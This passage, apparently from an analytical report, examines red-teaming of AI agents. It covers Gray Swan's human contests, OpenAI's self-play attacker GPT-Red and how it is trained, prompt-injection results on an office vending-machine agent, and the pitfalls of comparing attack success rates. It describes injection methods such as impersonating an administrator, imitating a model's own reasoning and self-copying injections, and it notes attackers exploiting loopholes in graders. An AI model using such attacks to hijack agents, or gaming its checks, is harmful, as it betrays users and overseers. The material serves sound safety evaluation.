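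The search also ran only once on each scenario, while many people started independently. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so starting over might have helped more than continuing to 800. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. That is an upper limit, since some scenarios are probably harder than others.

For a developer, the collective result is still more useful. A released product will face many attackers with different ideas, and one success may be enough to cause damage. Contestants found weaknesses in the nine scenarios where a single search found none. The search also seems to have contributed few new ideas. Nasr and colleagues looked through its attacks and noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the research literature or on the internet, though they describe this as only a quick look.

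### Why companies still pay people

AI companies have continued to fund human contests. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest so far, on prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads, such as web pages and forum posts. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, compared with $171,800 in the spring 2025 contest. New scenarios came out each week until early November. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

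A contest gives its sponsors many independent attempts from people with different backgrounds, which produced the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' trial. It also supplies new attacks to replace those that models have already learned to resist. Gray Swan's previous contest on this kind of injection had 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model. NIST, whose AI centre worked with Gray Swan on that research, calls such contests "a unique way" to assess security under attack. Both organisations have an interest in the contests, but the successful attacks are still evidence of weaknesses.

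People who can do this work are becoming harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, participants jailbroke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes, and clever ones could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust. Contestants now also have to attack agents that browse the web and use tools, which takes more technical skill than getting a chatbot to say something forbidden.

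Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The platform's community has stayed at about 15,000, but he thinks it would have shrunk if Gray Swan hadn't put in a lot of effort. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. To attract more people like that lawyer, the company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it can invite the best of them to work on tests for its clients.

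## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI reported that on a replica of Gray Swan's contest with 464 participants, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train attackers, including one for its Atlas browser (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train at the same time, so each side keeps facing stronger opponents.

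### Self-RedTeam, an academic forerunner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to be both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, deals with harmful requests, not prompt injection. The model rewrites a plain request as an attack, then answers it as the defender without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge model scores the exchange as a zero-sum game. Some of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, so it can't win by refusing everything.

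The researchers prove that, in a simplified version of the game, a perfectly trained defender would be safe. The judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, with harmful answers below 0 and plain refusals at 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt still drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the two sides wouldn't be at equilibrium.

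The proof has limited practical value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not reach a perfect equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge didn't give the answer a negative score. The experiments are more useful evidence. Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target, whose attacks narrowed to a few kinds as training went on.

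### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In OpenAI's system, the attacker and the defenders are separate models. Based on OpenAI's paper, one round of training with an agent that reads email might go like this:

1. The program gives a defender model an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a user's inbox.
2. It chooses a place where GPT-Red may write, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as making the defender send a private key to an outside address.
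3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, reads the results and revises them. It then submits one final attack, and the earlier attempts don't count.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red gets no reward.
5. The program puts a valid attack into the email, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack wanted. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

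The game isn't quite zero-sum, because neither side succeeds if the defender resists the attack but fails the task. Without a reward for finishing the task, the defender could learn to stop working whenever an email looked odd.

The checks are necessary because an attacker trained to succeed will exploit loopholes if it can, for example by changing text that no real attacker could reach. OpenAI lets GPT-Red alter only one tool result, such as the text an agent gets back from a search, or a few unimportant files. Language models and ordinary code then reject attacks that break the rules. Some exercises also limit the attack's length or require the attack to keep the format of a real tool result.

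GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, where its reward depends on how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The jailbreak checks reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. They also reject prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

Attackers still found loopholes, which exposed badly written rules rather than security weaknesses. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis and symbols, so an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

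GPT-Red can also write programs to test its attacks. In another exercise, the defender had to name the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red tried five wordings of an attack five times each. Four made the defender name the wrong brand every time and the fifth worked only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of those four. Using an attacker without this training, OpenAI also found that revising an attack after each query succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

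OpenAI calls GPT-Red's access to the defender black-box because GPT-Red never sees the defender's weights. But GPT-Red often sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to its tokens, and sometimes a full record of what the defender did, while many outside attackers would see neither.

### Why one defender wasn't enough

Training an attacker and a defender together doesn't necessarily prevent mode collapse. In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more likely to collapse, and they did worse against models they hadn't trained on.

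If defenders resist different kinds of attack, an attack that works on one may fail on another, so the attacker gets more reward by probing each for its particular weaknesses than by repeating the same attack. To test this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor them.

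This is reasonable evidence that having several defenders encourages diversity, but it comes from an early training run. For the finished GPT-Red, OpenAI bases its claim of diversity on researchers reading the attacks. It reports no measure of diversity like those that Tava or Beutel and colleagues used.

### The comparison with people

The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most of them, contestants had to write injected text that made the agent take a harmful action and kept its final reply from revealing this. Contestants knew which action they needed and could see the preceding conversation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

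The 13% that OpenAI gives for people probably reflects how often a typical human attack worked, since OpenAI's paper describes its measure as an average attack success rate. It is almost certainly not the share of scenarios that the contestants collectively beat. For their benchmark, the organisers kept at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, and 109 of those attacks had beaten GPT-5.1. People must therefore have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%.

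A developer worried about the best of many attackers should therefore compare GPT-Red's 84% with a human figure of at least 32%. GPT-Red's rate is still much higher, but people had less opportunity to attack GPT-5.1, which was added to the contest only in the second wave and received the fewest attempts of any model.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, the model it made GPT-Red from. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack per scenario without trying it out, it did about as well as people. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still with the same kind of access. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore came from repeated testing, which GPT-5.5 could do without special training. Contestants could also see the agent's response before they submitted an attack, but a program can keep revising long after a person would get bored.

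GPT-Red tended to query the target more than GPT-5.5 did, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of queries, so training added more than persistence. The benefit was clearest on hard tasks. When the two models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios, they made similar progress on the easier ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

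OpenAI says people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and it doesn't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general. In the contest, one contestant wrote a template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models.

### A vending machine and a new class of attack

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent, called Vendy, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real machine.

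This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system. But GPT-Red had a description of Vendy and a close copy to practise on, both of which an outsider would find hard to get. The attack that worked, in which GPT-Red pretended to be a trusted administrator, was also familiar. Contestants had impersonated a user or someone in authority in more than 111,000 of their attempts.

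An early version of GPT-Red also found a class of attack where the injected text imitates the target model's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team had never seen this before. OpenAI's paper describes the attack as independently novel when its attacker found it, and says academic researchers discovered it at around the same time.

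People were using the same idea in the contest in late 2025. It succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, the highest rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified. OpenAI doesn't give a date for its discovery, so its attacker may have found the idea first, but this isn't a clear case of a program finding something that people had missed.

The program seems to have made the idea much more reliable. OpenAI reports that the program's attacks of this type succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 when used as direct prompt injections. In that setting the attack comes in a user's message, while the human contestants had to hide theirs in material the agent read. The human figure also covers every attempt, good or bad, on 13 models. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that training helped.

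GPT-Red's most worrying discovery may be a prompt injection that copies itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes simulations in which an agent carried out the attacker's task and also copied the injection into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of infected agents, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations. Researchers had already published work on AI worms in 2024.

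OpenAI is now making self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, which suggests that it wasn't one when GPT-Red found the attack. If so, an automated search can find a kind of harm that wasn't one of its goals, though researchers still had to notice it.

### Automated attacks as training data

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks generated by GPT-Red. It had already used attacks from earlier attackers to train its models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

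More attacks don't always produce a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks, then trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successes. They tested both copies with three attacks neither had seen, on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be vulnerable.

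| Attacker | Tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after training, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith broke about twice as many tasks, but its attacks produced the weaker defence. The same happened in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. The test had only forty tasks, so the exact difference means little.

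The researchers attribute this at least partly to mode collapse. Both attackers have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks may learn to resist only those tricks.

The PIPETTE system sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one of the trained agents completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

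For OpenAI, this makes the variety of GPT-Red's attacks more important than their number. OpenAI has evidence that self-play helps the defender as well as the attacker. In a smaller experiment, it trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests they hadn't trained on.

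### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks from people and from its own attackers. OpenAI reports some results as attack success rates, which the table converts into the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted.

| Test | Resisted by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 100% |
| Automated attacks and scenarios held back from training | just over 50% to 89% |
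| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest replica | more than 96% |
| Automated attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 95.9% |
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | 99.95% |

The grader recorded one successful human attack, but OpenAI inspected it and found that this was a mistake. A developer who relied on the human attacks would therefore have concluded that the problem was solved, but the attacks and scenarios held back from training still exposed serious weaknesses. GPT-5.6 had trained on the less effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the held-back material included the more effective half. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each general area, such as web search, and all of its tests for coding agents.

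This is some of the best evidence that automated attacks can expose weaknesses that existing human attacks miss, but the comparison is uneven. The human attacks came from a fixed set written for older models, and many had succeeded only on models much weaker than GPT-5.1. OpenAI had chosen some of the automated attacks because they were especially effective. A fairer comparison would give people and GPT-Red the same amount of time to attack GPT-5.6.

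Reasoning may also have helped GPT-5.6 against the human attacks. OpenAI tested it at a high reasoning setting, while the contest organisers turned reasoning off for most models. When the organisers replayed the attacks on the open model Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it, so the effect was probably modest.

Some failures recorded in the held-back tests may not be real. OpenAI says its tests contain grading errors and ambiguous tasks, which sometimes make a perfect score impossible, but it doesn't estimate how many. The true robustness could therefore be somewhat higher than the reported figures.

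The figures also depend on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an August update in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, which an agent meets in emails, web pages or files. Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate. Two other versions did slightly better on indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Indirect attacks are the greater danger for an agent that reads material from strangers.

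OpenAI tested the models without the other safeguards that surround its products, so real attackers should find the deployed models harder to break. But these figures are averages over attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to them is unsurprising. This makes the most impressive figure, 99.95%, also the most circular. It shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but an attacker that uses different methods could do much better.

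In the test on the contest replica, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes the test much stronger than replaying fixed attacks. But the defender had trained last, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

For example, Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 resisted nearly all the attacks they had held back, but a new search still found attacks that worked. The equivalent test here would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and see how far its success rate recovers. That would be more informative than the current attacker's failures. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help it train a stronger attacker, so it may well run this test.

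The scenarios that OpenAI held back partly address the problem by testing whether GPT-5.6's resistance extends to new situations. The coding tests are especially useful because the model hadn't trained on prompt injections of that kind. However, OpenAI chose the scenarios, and its own attackers supplied many of the attacks.

Later models appear to keep improving, but there is little public evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures. For jailbreaks, it mentions internal and external testing and new rounds with OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

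OpenAI reported on GPT-6 Sol in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the model's resistance to direct attacks as 99.99%. The 97.13% figure for indirect attacks is second-hand, from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If the test is comparable with the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, a small improvement for a new generation of models.

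The two main outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol concern jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The model did well in FAR.AI's test and badly in RedDarwin's, but neither result contradicts OpenAI's findings on prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks that take several turns.

OpenAI did use other methods to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. In the model's system card, it reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. RedDarwin's success shows that a very large search can leave other weaknesses in place. It doesn't mean OpenAI's search failed, because RedDarwin's agents could choose a different attack for each request.

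OpenAI refuses to release GPT-Red, which is understandable for a model trained to hijack other models, but this means outsiders can't measure how varied its attacks are or try it on a competitor's model. They can still attack OpenAI's released models with their own methods. A new contest in which skilled people spent several weeks on prompt injections against GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 would test OpenAI's results better than another run of GPT-Red.

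## When attack success rates can be compared

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red (84%) with people (13%) would have looked different if OpenAI had counted the scenarios that contestants collectively beat. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this kind of problem is common, and that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

They use a medical trial to explain why. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual treatment. These numbers accurately describe the patients in the trial. But a doctor who says the new drug is better is also predicting how future patients will do, and that prediction can be wrong even if the trial was large. And if the researchers had counted two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would be invalid. Red-teaming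 papers make the equivalent mistake fairly often.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, α. A threat model determines what α is, and it has three parts:

- a success criterion s, which settles whether a reply really is a harmful answer to the request
- a distribution D of the requests that attackers might want answered
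- the attacker's conditions, such as the kind of access and the number of attempts

For a single attempt with attack τ on target L, the probability is:

α = P[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1], with the request P drawn from D

Nobody can observe s or D directly, so a real test uses a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D. The accuracy of the resulting rate depends on how closely the judge matches s and how well the list represents D.

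A comparison therefore has to pass two tests. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability. A larger sample helps with neither, because it reduces only the error due to chance. A researcher could define a harmful reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

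The Crucible comparison fails the coherence test as a measure of who writes better attacks, because the automated sessions sent far more queries. It is more relevant to whether users who automate solve more challenges.

### 89% against 31%

The paper's main example concerns Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does not change the harmful request, but varies the settings that control how randomly the target model samples its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

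For each request, Huang and colleagues sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection step lowered the rate only modestly, so the 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 replies was harmful. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps, then generated one reply with the final suffix and judged it.

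The difference in attempts could explain most of the gap. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Matching the number of replies is one reasonable way to make the test fair, but computing power also matters. With its usual settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times to find a suffix. Generation Exploitation needs far less computing power, so an attacker might prefer it. But someone who had run the model that many times to find a suffix would hardly give up after one reply, so the 31% applies to an attacker who is unlikely to exist. A threat model should specify whether the attacker is limited by queries, computing power or time.

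Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the settings mattered by sampling 49 replies to each request with every setting. On the 13B model, single replies succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting. The settings that made replies more random did better only when a request had many chances to succeed. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable. On the smaller 7B model, however, higher temperatures raised the success rate of single replies.

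### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repeating a plain request can produce a high success rate, a new jailbreak should have to beat that rate. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison with 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues had given each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but had tried the plain request only once.

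Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the replies very random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% when each request had a single attempt. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

The 83% and the 88% came from different judges, so the five-point difference means little. The result also depends on the requests, many of which were not very harmful. Repetition might do much worse on requests for dangerous help, which models are trained more strongly to refuse. Hughes and colleagues had already found that resending the plain text worked less well than making random changes to it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend Best-of-N as a harder baseline for new attacks.

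Readers often can't tell whether a paper has made this mistake, because researchers define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They also use the label "Top-1" for two different quantities. Suppose an attack has ten templates, and each works on a different tenth of the requests. The best single template succeeds on 10% of requests and trying all ten succeeds on 100%, and a paper could call either figure "Top-1". Correcting such a comparison usually requires detailed records of each attempt, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

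### When the "harmful" requests are harmless

The 160 requests are also the paper's main example of poor measurement validity. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests overall, and 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. But one of the adult content requests asks how subscriptions on adult websites work, which is harmless to explain, so the high rates don't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe.

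Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. That version banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. One request was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

In the one clear case, the request was for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused. Many of the other requests named no candidate or issue and asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials. A model can reply that it could and ask for details without writing anything. When one request was for talking points in favour of an unspecified policy, Llama 3 chose national health insurance.

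Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks for political lobbying succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this misleading, and they seem to be right. Shen and colleagues also found political lobbying to be the most vulnerable topic, but GPT-3.5 answered most of their questions about it without a jailbreak.

Harmless requests can also hide real differences between models. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests in a test are harmless, and every model answers those 20. If one model answers 5% of the other 80 and a second answers 10%, their attack success rates are 24% and 28%. The second model is twice as likely to answer a harmful request, but the two rates look nearly the same.

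Comparing success rates across categories is harder still, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A test set may contain mild questions about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, and a difference in success rates would then reflect how people wrote the test. Chouldechova and colleagues allow one exception, when the requests in each category are a representative sample of what real users ask. The rates then show which kind of harmful request the model answers more often in practice.

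### The spread across an attack's settings

Even with good requests and an equal number of attempts, researchers have to decide which version of an attack to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that publishing only one version's result is a mistake. They ran two attacks with many settings on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they combined its three sets of instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of revision. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a code in which some letters stand for others, then sends the harmful request in that code. They tested 36 settings of it, varying the number of letters left unchanged and the number of teaching examples.

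| Attack | Target | Average setting | Best setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A paper that reported 81% for bijection learning on Mistral would be accurate about the best setting, but the average setting did only a fifth as well. Meanwhile, every request succeeded with at least one setting. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the rate for every setting they tried, the share of requests that any setting broke, and a measure of the spread:

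(best rate − average rate) / best rate

This is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. It is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral.

In the full grid of results, the best setting for bijection learning on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so there was effectively no code. Among the settings that did change letters, the best rate on Mistral was 28%. The headline figure of 81% therefore mostly reflects how readily Mistral answers undisguised harmful requests, rather than the effect of the code.

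The proposed measures also have weaknesses, because the average and the measure of spread both depend on which settings the researchers chose to include. Leaving out the half of the settings that changed the most letters would raise the average on Mistral from 16% to 28% and lower the measure of spread to 0.65, although the attack would be the same.

The "any setting" figure has the same problem as Generation Exploitation, because it compares up to 36 chances per request with one chance at the best setting. Maple and colleagues say that different settings break different requests, but with PAIR this could be due to chance. If the three sets of instructions had each succeeded on requests at random, together they would have broken about 93% of requests on Mistral after three rounds and 96% on Qwen. They actually broke 88% and 93%. Running the best instructions three times might have worked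 just as well.

Maple and colleagues agree that the best success rate is worth publishing, but they point out that a real attacker can switch settings after a failure. This weakens the case some researchers would make for reporting only the best rate, that it represents what an attacker can actually do. A developer who fixes only the requests that the best setting broke would also miss some that other settings broke. The most useful part of their proposal is probably the simplest, which is to publish the results for every setting. Researchers have often run these tests already to choose which setting to report, so this would take little extra work. If they also published which requests each setting broke, readers could calculate whichever summary they needed.

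Their evidence comes from three small open models, because testing so many settings on leading closed models would have cost too much. Stronger models might show a different spread.

### Zero successes and the 3/n bound

Most of these problems make an attack look more effective than it is. Developers who want to use a low success rate as evidence that a model is safe have the opposite problem, because the measured rate may understate how vulnerable the model is.

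Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with it, at the usual 95% level, is the one that gives the result a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. A tester would need about three million attempts without a success to establish that an attack works less than once in a million attempts.

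According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios when the model acted as a browser agent. This is an excellent result, but the upper bound on the true success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. At that rate, about 23 of every 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. The true rate may well be much lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that.

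The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of what attackers will do. Repeated copies of one prompt at a temperature of zero are not independent. If attackers later find a new method, the old tests provide little evidence about whether it will work. For example, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, on which the static attack had never worked.

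Changing the model's task can matter as much as changing the attack. The technology site VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the final figure to 57.1%. The 1.5% upper bound on the success rate in the coding environment is therefore far too low for the graphical interface.

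### Severity and unnecessary refusals

An attack success rate usually gives every success the same weight. Suppose one model complies with five out of 100 harmful requests, all for insults, while another complies with one but gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The second model has the lower rate but is far more dangerous. Developers partly account for this. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity, and in one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scores replies by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm.

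A developer can also lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more requests. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero but would be useless, so evaluations should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests. PIGuard, for instance, blocked many prompt injections but also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

OpenAI plots how safely GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests against how often it refuses harmless ones, and reports that it does better than GPT-5.6 on both. This is better evidence of progress than a lower attack success rate alone, because simply making the model more cautious would have improved the first measure and worsened the second.

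Anthropic also tests harmful and harmless requests separately. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Because Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, the test of harmless requests doesn't show how often Fable 5.1's extra classifiers block legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards block legitimate work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. For biology, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards.

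### Two system cards from September 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show how difficult it is to compare companies. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. (Anthropic announced a newer version in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

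OpenAI's card alone measures resistance to attack in four ways. For jailbreaks from a fixed set, it reports the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. For jailbreaks over several turns, it reports the share of cases in which the model avoided unsafe help in all n attempts, and how this share changes as n rises. For indirect prompt injections by OpenAI's own attackers, it reports the share of individual queries that the model resisted. For Gray Swan's benchmark, it instead reports the attacker's success, as the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

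Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections by OpenAI's attackers, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. All four figures are legitimate, but the two tests give very different impressions. The number of attempts can't explain the whole difference, because 0.21% of injections succeeded in OpenAI's test, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give an attacker at most a 3.1% chance of success. Gray Swan's attacks must have been harder for Astra to resist, which is a good reason to include tests from outside the company.

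Anthropic reports a 15-attempt rate of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Astra's reported rate is more than eight times as high. The gap is large enough to suggest that Fable 5.1 is more robust on this benchmark, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much, because the test conditions may have differed. The models may have had different safeguards or reasoning settings. Some of either company's models may also have been used in the competitions that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic leaves such models out of its own comparison. The sets of attacks may have differed slightly too, since Anthropic describes 1,804 and OpenAI 1,810, but that difference is too small to matter much by itself.

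Safeguards can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against the browser agent of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the finished product's safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure what training has achieved, but the results are not comparable with those from a competitor's product tested with its safeguards on.

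Each section of Anthropic's card states whether the test used Mythos 5.1 or the more protected Fable 5.1. The card also reports prompt injection results separately for coding, computer use and browsing. A single average across these tasks would be much less useful, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show.

### Tracking one model under fixed conditions

Success rates are still useful when a developer changes only the model and keeps the requests, the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge the same. A difference in the rate is then reasonable evidence that robustness has changed. By this standard, if Sol and Astra both had their safeguards on, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between them is more informative than any comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its policies, graders and test data change.

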